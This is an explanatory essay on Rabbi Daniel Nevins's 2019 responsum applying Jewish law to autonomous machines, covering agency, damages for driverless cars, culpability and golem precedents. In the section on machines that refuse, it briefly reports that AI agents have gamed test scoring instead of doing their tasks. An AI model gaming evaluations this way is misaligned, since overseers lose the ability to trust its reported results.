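# Daniel Nevins on moral responsibility and agency when machines act autonomously

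## The 2019 responsum and the question it answers

On June 19, 2019, a committee of Conservative rabbis approved a legal opinion by one of its members, Rabbi Daniel Nevins, on artificial intelligence and machines that act without direct human supervision. The opinion applies halakhah, the body of Jewish religious law and practice, which covers ritual, money, injury and personal conduct. Much of it concerns who, if anyone, is responsible when a machine does something that could leave a person owing money or in breach of a commandment. For example, a driverless car might hit someone, or a kitchen machine might cook on the Sabbath.

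Nevins has sat on the committee since 1999, according to the *About* page of his website. He wrote the opinion while dean of the rabbinical school at the Jewish Theological Seminary in New York, which trains Conservative rabbis. Since July 2026 he has been senior rabbi of New North London Synagogue, the largest Conservative congregation in Britain, where the movement is called Masorti.

### The committee and its vote

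The opinion is a responsum, a rabbi's written, reasoned answer to a question of halakhah. The writer states the question, gathers the relevant biblical, Talmudic and later sources, argues from them to the new case and ends with rulings. *Halakhic Responses to Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Machines* (Nevins 2019) does this in 44 pages. Most of its argument starts from the Talmud, the ancient compilation of rabbinic debate. Nevins explains that he wrote it because academics had built a field of machine ethics without agreeing on which ethical system machines should follow, and halakhic authorities had taken almost no part in the field.

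The Committee on Jewish Law and Standards (CJLS) belongs to the Rabbinical Assembly, the international association of Conservative rabbis. Twenty-five rabbis have a vote on the committee. It usually discusses a paper at two separate meetings, and six votes in favor are enough to approve it, according to the Rabbinical Assembly. The committee could therefore, in principle, approve two papers that contradict each other. Nevins's paper was approved with eighteen votes in favor, including his own, none against, and no abstentions.

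Approval makes a responsum an official halakhic position of the Conservative movement, but each rabbi remains the *mara d'atra*, the religious decisor of a particular community, and may rule differently after considering the committee's position. Rabbi Tucker, in *Defense of the CJLS*, describes authority in the movement as shared. The committee can propose a Standard of Rabbinic Practice, which binds every member of the Rabbinical Assembly once the full convention enacts it. Congregational bodies such as the United Synagogue can also choose to follow only the committee's authoritative opinions, and have done so. The 2019 responsum is not a Standard, so a Conservative rabbi who read Nevins's sources differently could give a congregant different guidance about a driverless car.

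One of the eighteen, Rabbi Pamela Barmash (2019), added a short agreeing opinion, *Concurrence to Rabbi Daniel Nevins*. Such opinions have no official status. She makes one point, about the Sabbath, and does not discuss Nevins's treatment of damage. She starts from the version of the commandment in Deuteronomy, where the Israelites rest so that their servants may rest too, and recalls how often Jews have nonetheless relied on non-Jewish labor on that day. She concludes from this that guidelines for AI machines should let people observe Sabbath rest and benefit from it.

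A rabbi may accept the ruling, but Nevins notes in a footnote that governments rarely enforce halakhic rulings as they do their own laws, even in Israel. He still expects observant Jews to consult the rulings when they decide how to use the machines. He also thinks religious argument sometimes influences civil law, especially where that law is unsettled or controversial, and he points to Jewish participation in bioethics debates as a model.

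Nevins has had to defend this hope in person. In *Torah and Technology*, a Jewish Standard profile from the time of his book of the same name, he recalls a conference where someone asked why an outsider should care about a Jewish view of genetic engineering. He called the question fair and answered that rabbis look after a three-thousand-year-old tradition that may hold relevant ideas, and that religious leaders can help wary communities come to terms with a radical innovation. The second reason would hold even if the tradition had nothing useful to offer, so his defense seems to depend mostly on the first. When Nevins writes that a user is "liable", he is usually not predicting what a court will make the user pay.

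### The three questions

Nevins sets himself three questions, here in paraphrase:

1. Do Jews bear liability under halakhah for what machines do on their behalf, such as labor on the Sabbath?
2. Should engineers build principles from halakhah into autonomous systems for transport, medicine, war and similar fields, and let those systems make life-or-death decisions?
3. Could a robot fulfill a commandment, or do anything else that has effect in halakhah? Could an artificial agent ever count as a person, or as a Jew?

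Responsibility comes up mainly in the first question, but the numbered ruling on that question at the end of the responsum deals only with the Sabbath, where Nevins finds a restriction of the mildest kind. Nevins spends several pages discussing whether anyone has to pay when a driverless car causes an accident, but he gives no numbered ruling on it. Readers have to piece together his view from two earlier parts of the responsum, one on the law of agency (when one person's act counts as another's) and one on the law of damages.

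The second question bears on responsibility only where Nevins insists that humans keep authority over life and death. The answer to the third determines whether the machine itself could ever be held responsible. Other parts of the responsum matter much less here. For instance, Nevins works out whose life a car should protect when a fatal crash is unavoidable, and how far a robot may help in a ritual. Those questions concern what the machine should do, and a person could settle them without knowing who would be held responsible afterwards.

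### Three meanings of "responsible"

The English word "responsible" can mean owing money, having broken a ritual law, or deserving moral blame, and these need separate treatment. Nevins deals with all three but does not always say when he moves from one to another. At one point he writes of "moral liability", which conflates two of them.

Suppose a Sabbath-observant passenger tells a driverless taxi to drive across town on a Saturday afternoon, and on the way the taxi crushes a parked bicycle. Whether the passenger owes the cyclist the price of a new one is a question for the law of damages. Whether the passenger has broken the Sabbath is a separate question, which would arise even if the taxi had touched nothing. A third question is whether the passenger is to blame. If the passenger knew that this taxi had a faulty sensor and took it anyway, that would be wrong even if, by luck, the bicycle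 survived.

The answers can vary independently. If the trip took place on a Tuesday, the Sabbath question would not arise, but the cyclist's claim would be the same. When a careful passenger rides in a well-maintained taxi, there may be nothing to blame anyone for, but the cyclist still has no bicycle and somebody may still have to pay.

The older sources Nevins cites draw similar distinctions. Maimonides, the twelfth-century codifier of Jewish law, describes someone who tells another person to smash a third person's dishes and promises that the smasher won't have to pay. The smasher must pay anyway. The instigator owes nothing, but Maimonides calls that person wicked and a partner in the sin. Rabbi Aharon Lichtenstein, a leading Orthodox scholar who died in 2015, considered a different distinction between ritual and monetary law, in which liability for Sabbath labor depends on the act and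 liability for damage depends on the result.

A user who owes nothing for harm done by a machine may still have done wrong. Nevins grants that clever use of autonomous machines might let people escape legal liability for real harm, and then asks, "Once we have delegated duties to smart machines, are we absolved of responsibility?" His question makes sense only if people can be responsible for harm even when they owe nothing for it.

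### What "autonomous" meant in 2019

Nevins calls machines autonomous only "in a very limited sense". Someone gives the machine a task and the capacity to finish it within certain limits, and it does so, usually by following a series of "if…then" rules. It cannot set its own goals or refuse an order that falls within its limits. Nevins also cites Amitai and Oren Etzioni, two writers on AI ethics, who define autonomy as a computer's ability to follow a complex algorithm in response to its surroundings without real-time human input.

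Nevins's examples include weapons and cars. Engineers distinguish weapon systems with a human "in the loop", who must authorize each use of force, from those with a human "on the loop", who can cancel an attack. A third kind informs people only after it has acted. Nevins counts a weapon as fully autonomous when people let it decide and act, even if they still choose the goal and review the result. Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, claimed ten million miles of autonomous driving by October 2018. But most self-driving vehicles still only assisted a human driver, and Nevins describes the two highest levels on the car industry's automation scale as still on the horizon.

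"If…then" rules were already a poor description of much of the AI of 2019. Earlier in the responsum, Nevins himself mentions neural networks with up to 150 hidden layers, which he calls thoroughly inscrutable to people and which nobody wrote as a list of rules. This probably doesn't weaken his argument much, because it rests on the claims that the machine cannot choose its goals and cannot refuse. Those claims could be true of a machine that learns and false of some future machine that follows rules.

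Nevins describes a machine's progress toward moral agency using a scale from *Moral Machines* (2009), by the ethicist Wendell Wallach and the philosopher Colin Allen. They place machines on a grid, with autonomy on one axis and sensitivity to ethical considerations on the other, and mark three levels.

The lowest is operational morality. The machine works within limits that reflect its programmers' moral principles, but does no moral reasoning itself. An aircraft autopilot is the standard example. Its programmers did not want to hurt passengers, so they stopped it from banking or changing altitude faster than most passengers can tolerate, except to avoid a collision. The autopilot has high autonomy because it can fly within those limits for hours with nobody touching the controls. Its ethical sensitivity is low because it never assesses how its actions affect the people on board. By contrast,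 a program that recommends drug doses to a doctor has low autonomy, because it only advises. Nevins cautions that well-intentioned design can still fail, citing two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft that crashed in 2018 and 2019 after automated systems malfunctioned, killing everyone aboard.

Wallach and Allen's next category is functional morality, which they ascribe to machines that can judge, at least in part, the moral significance of what they do. Wallach explains in *From Asimov's laws to real world challenges* why machines need it. The designer of a simple machine in a limited setting may be able to foresee every option and program a response to each. As machines become more autonomous, they have more possible courses of action than any designer can settle in advance, so they need some capacity to assess moral challenges for themselves. An article in Philosophy Now puts the threshold at the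 point where engineers can no longer predict how a system will behave with new inputs. By that test, the inscrutable networks Nevins describes already needed functional morality in 2019, but Nevins judged that the machines of the time had no well-developed capacity for moral reasoning.

Full moral agency is the highest level. Nevins reports that no artificial agent could reach it in 2019, and that it may be neither feasible nor desirable, depending on one's theory of ethics.

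In *Why Machine Ethics?*, Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006), who devised this scale, took up the engineering problem of getting machines to act *as if* they were moral agents and put off the question of whether a machine can be genuinely ethical. They did not intend the scale to measure how much blame a machine can bear. They wrote that a system that ignorantly causes harm might deserve no more blame than a toaster that catches fire, though its designers might be at fault. They wanted machines to behave better because a machine can hurt people even when it is not to blame. *Black Box Deployed* (2025) makes a similar distinction for language models. It proposes that they should show "functional autonomy", meaning that they can handle complex moral tasks without constant oversight, but denies that they have metaphysical free will.

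Nevins also wonders whether machines that progress from operational to functional morality might one day reach full moral agency and become persons, responsible for their own conduct. Better moral performance alone would not show that they had, because a car could become very good at weighing harms without it making sense to blame the car.

### What he has said since

Nevins has returned to the subject several times, speaking for himself and not for the committee. In *Artificial Intelligence*, on his website, he still summarizes the responsum as finding that a human must remain responsible, especially in matters of life and death.

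- In 2023 he published an essay, New Jersey Jewish News' *Thinking about AI*, in response to the new large language models. It corrects his earlier picture of the technology: machines had gone from applying algorithms that people wrote to drawing their own conclusions from texts, images and sounds. His view of blame stayed where it was. AI is a tool, he wrote, and "bears no moral responsibility for its errors".
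- In 2024 Izzun Books published *Torah and Technology: Circuits, Cells, and the Sacred Path*, a date that comes from the encyclopedia entry *Daniel S. Nevins*. Much of the book grew out of his work for the committee. According to the Jewish Standard, its chapter on AI asks the same three sets of questions as the responsum, and Nevins illustrates the first with a driverless trip to the grocery store.
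- On January 26, 2026 he gave a talk for the synagogue Or Zarua, over Zoom because of a blizzard. The announcement, Or Zarua's *Don’t Delegate Your Soul* (2026), turns to AI agents that make purchases and reservations for their users, and warns that handing them the power to decide can weaken people's own abilities. Among the restraints Judaism offers, it lists an owner's liability for damage by domesticated animals.
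- On July 6, 2026 he delivered the Louis Jacobs Memorial Lecture in London, on whether Judaism can survive the AI revolution. By the account in Masorti Judaism's *The 20th Annual Louis Jacobs Memorial Lecture* (2026), he argued that narrow legal rules are not enough for technologies without precedent, and that the values behind the Torah must guide the reasoning too. He also urged Jews to resist letting machines take the place of personal responsibility.

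## Agency, and whether a machine can take the blame

Halakhah lets people do many legal acts through someone else. The Mishnah, the early rabbinic code on which the Talmud comments, allows a man to betroth a woman through an agent and a woman to accept through one. The Talmud applies the same idea to divorce, tithes and purchases, and at Kiddushin 41b gives the general rule that a person's agent is like that person. The proof is a verse in Exodus that has the whole community slaughter the Passover lamb. Only one person does the slaughtering, so that person's act must count as everyone's.

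Nevins begins with this rule because a machine that runs errands looks a lot like an agent. If it is one, its acts count as the user's own. Most of his argument is about the rule's limits. For example, an agent who separates tithes must be Jewish, because only Jews owe them. An elephant or a monkey may deliver the food that is set down to extend how far a Jew can walk on the Sabbath, but only if the sender watches and a person receives the food. Nevins infers that a non-human carrier may perform the middle of a task if an obligated person begins and completes it. "Obligated" here means bound by the commandments, and so answerable for breaking them.

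### When the agent does wrong

Suppose Reuven tells Shimon to fetch an ox from a neighbor's barn, and Shimon steals it. The Talmud holds Shimon liable, not Reuven, under the rule that there is no agency for wrongdoing. It reasons that when a master and a student give conflicting orders, one should obey the master. God is the master here, so Shimon should have ignored Reuven. Nevins adds that Reuven remains morally culpable, like the instigator in Maimonides's case of the smashed dishes.

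Commentators disagree about why the sender is not held responsible. According to Mishnah Yomit, the medieval commentator Rashi thought that the agent's duty to God makes the appointment itself defective. Rabbi Joshua Falk, writing around 1600, thought that the sender can plead, "I expected him to refuse." Yeshivat Har Etzion's *A Shaliach for an Aveira* reports a ruling based on similar reasoning, cited by Rabbi Moses Isserles, the sixteenth-century Polish codifier, that if the agent is a known offender, who will probably go through with it, the agency is valid and the sender is responsible. A machine that always obeys would seem to be in the same position, since nobody could claim to have expected it to refuse.

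### The courtyard that steals

At Bava Metzia 10b, the Talmud discusses something closer to a machine, a courtyard. An ownerless object that lands in a courtyard becomes the property of the courtyard's owner, even if the owner never touches it. Reish Lakish held that the courtyard acquires the object as the owner's agent. But an older source makes a thief liable when the stolen object turns up in the thief's courtyard. If the courtyard is the thief's agent, this seems to contradict the rule that there is no agency for wrongdoing.

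The Talmud records two answers:

- Ravina says that the rule protects a sender only when the agent is obligated. A courtyard is not, so the sender is liable.
- Rav Sama says that the rule protects a sender only when the agent could have refused. A courtyard cannot keep anything out, so the sender is liable.

An objection to Ravina follows. In the society the Talmud assumes, wives and slaves did not control their own assets and could not pay the fine for theft. Does that make a man liable when he tells his wife to steal? The Talmud says no. She and the slave are obligated not to steal, and they only lack the means to pay. If the woman later divorces, or the slave goes free, the payment falls due. (Nevins pauses here to acknowledge how offensive the comparison of women to slaves is.)

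Nevins concludes from this passage that a machine meets neither condition, because it is not obligated and has no free will. Liability therefore stays with the person who gave it the task. He finds it as absurd to whip a driverless car for "murdering" a pedestrian as to punish a courtyard for "stealing" a goat.

Two details of his reading are open to question. He sometimes lists the inability to pay among the machine's deficiencies, but the case of the wife and the slave shows that the ability to pay is irrelevant. A machine with its own bank account would still fail Ravina's test, because it would have no duty to break. He also concludes that the courtyard is not really an agent, but both answers seem to assume that it is one and explain why its owner gets no protection. This matters because if a machine is not an agent, the passage does not show how its act becomes the user's responsibility.

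### Fire in the hands of a child

A harder problem is a rule that Nevins quotes in Hebrew in a footnote but does not discuss. In Posen Library's *Mishnah Bava Kamma*, someone who causes a fire through a minor or a mentally incompetent person is exempt in human law and liable only under the law of Heaven. If the person sent is competent, that person is liable. By Nevins's reasoning, liability for a small child's act should return to the sender, because the child is no more obligated than a courtyard. But no one is liable in a human court, as Fuchsberg Center's *Kiddushin, Daf Mem Bet, Part 5* points out.

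Nevins does cite a rule that points the other way. The Mekhilta, an early rabbinic commentary, holds an owner liable for handing sheep to a minor who then lets them graze in someone else's field. But a later commentary cited in Nevins's notes explains that this owner has left the animals unguarded, so the liability is for failing to watch one's property, which belongs to the law of damages.

Later authorities have tried to square the child with the courtyard. Dafyomi.co.il's *The Reason Why Ein Shali'ach L'Devar Aveirah*, a study guide whose Hebrew title refers to the rule of no agency for wrongdoing, sets out the main positions:

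- Isserles follows Ravina's test in his gloss on Hoshen Mishpat 182:1, part of the standard code of Jewish law. If the agent is not obligated, there is agency even for wrongdoing. Nevins quotes this gloss. In a later gloss, at 348:8, Isserles is more cautious and attributes the sender's liability to "some."
- Rabbi Joseph ibn Habiba, a medieval Spanish commentator, treats a child too young to tell a stone from a nut as a courtyard. Such a child makes no real choice, so the sender is liable.
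- Rabbi Shabbetai ha-Kohen, a seventeenth-century critic of Isserles, replies that a child cannot be an agent at all, and uses the fire rule as his proof. A courtyard is different because it is its owner's own domain. He thinks most authorities follow Rav Sama, and that the courtyard is the only thing that can be an agent for wrongdoing in this way.
- Rabbi Jacob Lorberbaum, writing later still, divides the question. A child's act cannot take legal effect for the sender, as a betrothal would, but it can make the sender liable where agency for wrongdoing exists.

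The inference from "the machine is not obligated" to "the user is liable" is therefore a defensible but disputed ruling. It holds under Isserles's view. Under ha-Kohen's, it depends on whether a machine is more like a courtyard or a child. Someone whose own car does harm looks more like the owner of a courtyard, while a passenger in a hired taxi looks more like a person who sends fire with somebody else's child. Even for courtyards, ha-Kohen confines the rule to the thief's double payment, a fine that rabbinic courts no longer collect. Dafyomi.co.il suggests, however, that an owner might still owe the value of goods later lost.

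The fire rule supports Nevins on blame, because someone who sends fire with a child still answers to Heaven. According to Tosafot, a set of medieval commentaries on the Talmud, someone who sends it with a competent adult is completely exempt, so choosing a carrier who lacks judgment leaves the sender worse off. In other accounts, such as Yeshivat Har Etzion's, Heaven also punishes someone who sends a competent wrongdoer. On either view, the user of a machine can't use its incompetence as a moral excuse.

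Nevins could have used a better precedent, a case from tractate Me'ilah described in Dafyomi.co.il's *When Do We Say Ein Shali'ach L'Devar Aveirah?* Someone sends a child to a grocer with money that turns out to belong to the Temple. If the child does as told, the sender has committed the offense of misusing Temple property. The Talmud objects that a child cannot be an agent. One sage answers that the child is like a bucket, and another that the child is like the monkey or elephant carrying food for the Sabbath. In both answers, the sender is liable because his wishes were carried out, even though what carried them out had no understanding. The case gives Nevins the example he needs of a person who is legally liable for acting through a mindless carrier that is not a true agent. But misuse of Temple property is a recognized exception to the rule that there is no agency for wrongdoing, so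 it's unclear how far the precedent extends.

Dafyomi.co.il also records a difficulty about the Sabbath. Telling a non-Jew to work on the Sabbath breaks only a rabbinic restriction, but it should break biblical law if the act of an agent who isn't obligated counts against the sender. The same reasoning would make a Saturday ride in a driverless taxi a biblical offense, which is much harsher than Nevins's ruling. One answer is that resting on the Sabbath is a duty of one's own body, like wearing ritual fringes, and agency doesn't apply to such duties. That would preserve his lenient ruling, although he reaches it by a different argument.

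### Why he thinks a machine cannot be culpable

A machine might owe nothing and still deserve blame, so Nevins needs a separate argument about culpability. He relies less on the Talmud here than on a view of what moral agents are like. Free will is one requirement for moral agency, but he concedes in a footnote that modern scientists and ancient Jewish sources have disputed whether humans have it. Legal and religious systems presume that they do, so he needs a reason not to presume the same of a machine that behaves as if it chooses.

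Nevins's reason is mostly that machines lack feelings. He writes that they "cannot feel responsible, fear failure, or love," and that they have no sense of self and no experience of obligation, concern or guilt. Love and fear seem less relevant than obligation, since a thief who loves nobody and fears nothing is still to blame for stealing. But it seems unfair to blame something that cannot grasp that an act is forbidden, so his argument probably depends mostly on the experience of obligation.

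Nevins considers a challenge from the neuroscientist Michael Graziano, who thinks engineers could build a computer that reports its own awareness much as people do. Nevins replies that such a machine could mimic the reports and still lack the sense of responsibility for others that he calls the essence of ethics. He doesn't say how an observer could tell the difference.

### The golem, the ox and the child

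Rabbis debated the standing of artificial people long before computers. In the Talmud, Rava creates a man and sends him to Rabbi Zeira. The man does not answer when spoken to, so Rabbi Zeira tells him to return to dust. Later tradition called such a creature a golem. Rabbi Tzvi Ashkenazi, who died in 1718, asked whether a golem could count toward the ten people needed for certain prayers. He saw some support in the Talmud, which treats anyone who raises an orphan as having given birth to the child, since a golem is likewise the handiwork of the righteous. But he reasoned that Rabbi Zeira would not have destroyed the golem if it could have been useful in this way, so it must not count. He also concluded that destroying it was not murder, because he read a verse in Genesis as limiting murder to the killing of people formed inside another person.

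His son, Rabbi Jacob Emden, went further and called the golem an animal in human form. He thought it had followed gestures, as a trained dog does, without understanding speech.

These rulings are limited evidence about blame, because whether a golem counts toward a quorum is a question about membership, separate from whether it could be at fault. Grossman (2024), in *Jewish Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence and Synthetic Biology*, notes that Ashkenazi never explains whether the golem is excluded because it is not Jewish or because it is not human. Grossman also cites a rebuttal that Rabbi Zeira may have destroyed the golem because it was dangerous.

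Emden writes in his responsum that minors and the mentally incompetent count as people in every respect except the commandments, and that anyone who kills one is guilty. Yet Torah In Motion's *Yevamot 114* explains that neither group is liable for damage it causes. A small child is therefore a person but not culpable. According to Yeshivat Har Etzion's *The Status of a Minor Regarding Mitzvot*, rabbinic authorities have left open whether the commandments don't apply to a child at all or the child is only exempt from punishment. On either view, proving that a machine was a person would not prove that it could be culpable.

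Halakhah also has legal procedures for things that are not persons. Nevins mentions the Mishnah's rule that a domestic animal accused of a capital offense must be tried by a court of 23 judges, as a human defendant would be. Rabbi Eliezer would have let people kill a wolf or a lion without a trial, but Rabbi Akiva required the court for almost every animal, and the law follows him. Nevins cites the scholar Beth Berkowitz, who thinks the rabbis came close to treating animals as subjects capable of guilt. But the trial may be only a careful way of deciding whether to destroy a dangerous animal. If so, a court could order the destruction of a dangerous machine without blaming it.

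By 2023 machines could talk, which removed one of the two traditional reasons for denying that a golem was human. In his essay for New Jersey Jewish News, Nevins argues that speech was never the foundation of human worth. A person who cannot speak is still a person, made in the image of God, and humans matter because of their relationships to each other, to morality and to God. He compares a language model to a thumb drive full of sacred texts, which is "neither wise nor stupid, virtuous nor guilty," though he admits the likeness is only partial. Nevins gives a good reason not to infer personhood from fluent speech. His claim about blame rests on a different premise, that AI has no sense of meaning, which he does not defend in any detail.

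The responsum is less settled about future machines. Nevins's example of a machine that might eventually qualify as a full moral agent is an assistant that notices its user is an alcoholic and declines to drive to the liquor store until a relative or doctor has been consulted. He promises to return to this possibility, but his later statements are inconsistent. He sometimes says that machines "currently" lack a sense of self, which leaves room for change, but elsewhere he describes a permanent limit, saying that engineers can manufacture intelligence "but not the soul."

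### Machines that refuse

Scribe Quarterly's *On One Foot* (2025) reprinted the paragraph in which Nevins says that machines cannot set independent goals or refuse orders within their limits. Its commentary calls the six years since he wrote it "several lifetimes for AI" but keeps his conclusion, arguing that a human must ultimately answer for any religious advice a chatbot gives. His premise has held up less well than his conclusion, because chatbots now routinely decline requests they could carry out, and AI agents have gamed the scoring of tests instead of doing the tasks.

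A defender of the premise could say that a refusal only shows where the developer set the limits. That explanation is plausible for a chatbot trained to refuse requests for bomb recipes, but it fits less well when an agent cheats in a way its developer never intended. Still, acting against instructions does not prove moral agency. In Emden's family story, the golem scratched its maker's face as he was destroying it, and Emden does not suggest that it had sinned.

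The new evidence bears on Rav Sama's condition, that the agent could have refused. It leaves Ravina's untouched, because declining a request does not make a machine obligated. Nevins treats the two conditions as compatible in the end. But Dafyomi.co.il gives cases where they produce different results. In one, a priest, who may not marry a divorcee, asks a non-priest to betroth one to him. The agent is free to refuse, but the prohibition does not apply to him. A machine that can decline requests would be in much the same position:

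| Who carries out the act | Obligated? | Could refuse? | Sender, under Ravina | Sender, under Rav Sama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A competent adult told to steal | Yes | Yes | Exempt | Exempt |
| A courtyard | No | No | Liable | Liable |
| A non-priest acting for the priest | No | Yes | Liable | Exempt |
| A machine as Nevins described it in 2019 | No | No | Liable | Liable |
| A machine that can decline | No | Arguably | Liable | Exempt |

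Nevins probably now has to choose between Ravina and Rav Sama, which he did not have to do in 2019. If the machine's refusals count as real choices, Rav Sama's rule frees the user from liability. The machine would still not be liable, so nobody would be liable through agency. To hold a human liable this way, Nevins would have to rely on Ravina and Isserles, against the many authorities who ha-Kohen says follow Rav Sama.

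A user might also deceive the machine, for example by telling a shopping agent that a stranger's credit card is the user's own. AllDaf's *Shali'ach L'Devar Aveirah B'Shogeg* discusses a similar case, in which a thief sends someone to collect an ox and pretends to own it. Tosafot hold the thief liable, because an agent who suspects nothing can be expected to obey. On this view, a machine's ability to refuse would not excuse a user who had tricked it. Ibn Habiba and ha-Kohen deny that there is agency even when the agent has been deceived.

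### Could intelligence bring free will with it?

Grossman, an Orthodox scholar, presents a medieval view that challenges Nevins more directly. Gersonides, a fourteenth-century philosopher, held that free will is inseparable from intelligence, so anything truly intelligent must have it. Grossman infers that a machine with real human-level intelligence would have free will, if anyone could build one. He is unsure whether it would also have the impulses that lead people to choose badly. Gersonides thought that the intelligences moving the heavens were free but always chose well, because they had no bodies to give them bad impulses.

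Grossman also compares such a machine to a slave. The Mishnah makes owners liable for their oxen but not for their slaves, because slaves have minds of their own and an angry one could burn a neighbor's grain to ruin the owner. An intelligent machine might do the same, so he suggests that its owner should be exempt. But he also raises the public policy concern that nobody would then have a reason to make the machines safe.

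Nevins could deny that today's systems have intelligence in Gersonides's sense, since he thinks machines process patterns without understanding what they mean. But this reply gets weaker as the systems improve, and he has a better one in Ravina's condition. A slave was obligated not to steal and would have to pay the fine once free, but free will alone would not put a machine in that position. Rabbi Tzadok of Lublin, a Hasidic thinker whom Grossman also discusses, made a similar point about the golem. He suggested that even if it counted as human and Jewish, it would not be obligated, because God addressed the commandments to the children of Israel and the golem has no living soul to receive reward or punishment. Another Hasidic rabbi, Gershon Leiner, disagreed and thought a fully sentient artificial man would be human "for all matters." If Leiner is right, a sufficiently advanced machine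 might meet both conditions. Its user could then no longer rely on its being a mere tool, and its victims could no longer count on holding the user liable.

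## What the owner or user owes

The law of agency suits the case of a user who sends a machine to steal, but not an accident, such as a driverless car hitting a bicycle. Nevins also points out that the car's occupants are passengers who do not direct it and may not understand its software, so he asks whether it is reasonable to make them pay for an accident. To answer, he turns to the law of damages, which the Talmud discusses mainly in tractate Bava Kamma.

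### Arrows, oxen and fires

Halakhah distinguishes between harm a person causes directly and harm their property causes. Someone who shoots an arrow is responsible for whatever it hits, even though they no longer control it. Lack of intent does not excuse direct harm. According to a mishnah in Sefaria's *AI and Halachah*, a person is "always forewarned" and must pay in full even for dishes they break while asleep.

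Property includes animals, pits and fires. Nevins, in *From Mishpatim to MobileEye*, a sermon he gave while the responsum was still a draft, describes reasonable expectation as a major consideration in these cases. People expect an ox to eat and to tread on things, but not to gore. Maimonides sets out what the owner pays in *The Laws of Damage to Property*:

- **Tooth and foot.** An animal does damage by eating or walking in its usual way. The owner pays in full if this happens on the victim's land, and nothing if it happens in a public place, where the animal has a right to walk.
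- **The innocent ox.** An ox with no record of goring gores another animal. The owner pays half the loss, and only out of the value of the ox.
- **The warned ox.** An ox known to gore does it again. The owner pays in full, if necessary from the best property he has.

*Mishnayos Bava Kamma Perek 1 Mishnah 4* gives these same sums for the innocent and the warned ox. An ox counts as warned once it has gored three times and its owner has received a warning each time. Wolves, lions, bears, leopards and snakes count as warned from the start.

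Someone who lights a fire pays for what it burns. But Nevins writes that the person is not fully liable if the fire was safe under normal conditions and an unusually strong wind carried it next door, because part of the cause was absent when they lit it. Authorities disagree about longer chains of events, such as when a thrown stone ricochets and loosens another stone that falls and breaks something.

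Indirect harm falls into two further categories, garmei and grama. A court can enforce payment for garmei, which Nevins says must generally be direct, immediate and certain, but not for grama. Grama is still wrong. A Talmudic statement in Sefaria's collection forbids it, and a later ruling there holds that whoever causes it is liable before Heaven.

### The plow and the donkey

Nevins takes most of his argument about driverless cars from a 2018 article by Rabbis Yosef Sprung and Yisrael Meir Malka in *Tehumin*, an Israeli journal of halakhah and society. An earlier authority, Rabbi Avraham Yeshaya Karelitz, had held people liable for cars and motorized plows they set in motion, even after they let go of the controls. Sprung and Malka think a driverless car is different because it acts independently, in ways its user could not have anticipated.

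Sprung and Malka take their main precedent from the laws of the Sabbath. A farmer who plows with an animal on the Sabbath is fully liable, but someone who loads a package onto a walking donkey is not. The Talmud explains this partly on technical grounds. Full liability for carrying requires one person to lift the object, move it and put it down, and here the donkey does the moving. Nahmanides, a thirteenth-century Spanish commentator, adds that the farmer controls the yoked animal, which is "no more than a tool in the hands of an artisan," while the donkey walks by itself and pays only some attention to its driver. Sprung and Malka compare the driverless car to the donkey because it stops, turns, avoids obstacles and changes its route without the user's help.

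They have several other arguments:

- **Second force.** Someone who ties up a victim in the path of a stream and releases the water is a murderer. If the water reaches the victim less directly, as a flood, its force may count as independent of the person who released it. A car that does damage on the way to the office could count as a second force in the same way.
- **Animals that direct themselves.** Setting a dog on an enemy is forbidden, but the dog does the biting, so the law does not treat the person as the direct cause.
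- **Permitted harm.** Two people who collide while running in a park both had a right to run there and knew the risk. Unless one of them was reckless, neither is liable. Sprung and Malka expect people to accept the risk of driverless cars in the same way as the cars become common.
- **No fault.** By Grossman's account, they also argue that liability requires fault, and that someone who uses a car the authorities consider safe is not at fault.

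Their conclusion covers freak accidents and failures that the user could not have anticipated, but it would not cover everything a car does by itself. The JC reports that in his 2026 London lecture, Nevins described driverless cars that had learned to match the speed of other traffic, even above the limit. An owner who knows that a car does this can anticipate that it will speed.

Nevins calls the article's treatment of damages "excellent" but thinks its scope is too narrow. The article does not settle whether the machine decides as an extension of its owner or as an independent actor, or whether to sort machines into innocent and warned. He also complains that it leaves out offenses other than damage, such as riding on the Sabbath, and the question of how to build Jewish principles into the car's software.

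A more serious problem is that the donkey's independence reduces its owner's liability for Sabbath labor without removing liability for damage. Maimonides counts a donkey that breaks something with its load as a case of "foot," along with a calf pulling a cart, and the owner pays in full if the damage occurs on the victim's land. Lichtenstein's distinction between act and result would explain why the two kinds of liability differ. Nevins quotes Lichtenstein later in the responsum but doesn't use the point against Sprung and Malka. Their argument is stronger for a user who does not own the car, since that person is responsible only for his or her own actions.

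Nahmanides is also an awkward authority to cite for leniency about accidents. He takes literally the rule that a person is always forewarned, and applies it even to overwhelming accidents. Tosafot, however, exempt people when events were basically out of their control, and Dinonline's *Car Accidents in Halacha* (2017) notes that Isserles rules with them. Grossman asks why the user of a driverless car should be exempt when Nahmanides would hold someone liable even if an extraordinary wind blew them off a roof. Sprung and Malka rely on Rabbi Asher Weiss, a contemporary authority, who thinks that even Nahmanides meant only people who could have avoided the situation, but a passenger could also have avoided it by walking.

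Official approval may not remove all responsibility either. Sefaria's sources include the rule that a doctor who practices with a court's permission and injures a patient by mistake owes nothing under human law but is still liable before Heaven.

### A $10,000 accident

Suppose a driverless car, with its owner riding in it, hits a parked car and does $10,000 of damage. Nevins does not work out any sums, but the categories give very different answers:

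| The car counts as | On a public street | On the victim's driveway |
|---|---|---|
| A tool in the user's hand | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| An innocent ox that gores | Up to $5,000 | Up to $5,000 |
| A warned ox that gores | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| An animal walking normally ("foot") | Nothing | $10,000 |
| A second force | Nothing | Nothing |

If the machine is a tool, its user is in the position of the archer and pays in full, unless the accident was so far out of the user's control that Isserles's exemption applies. Ordinary cars already raise the question of where a person's own act ends. According to Queens Jewish Link's *Car Accidents and Adam HaMazik*, a driver is liable for damage the car does, but authorities dispute what happens when a car rolls down a hill by itself. One of them treats a parked car that blows up as damage by property only.

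The owner of an innocent ox owes half the damage, but never more than the ox is worth. In Maimonides's example, an ox worth 20 zuz (a silver coin) kills one worth 200, leaving a carcass worth 100. Half the loss is 50 zuz, but the owner can hand over the 20-zuz ox and say, "Take it and depart." If the driverless car is a wreck worth $3,000, its owner can likewise hand it over and owe nothing more. Nevins mentions half-damage but not this limit.

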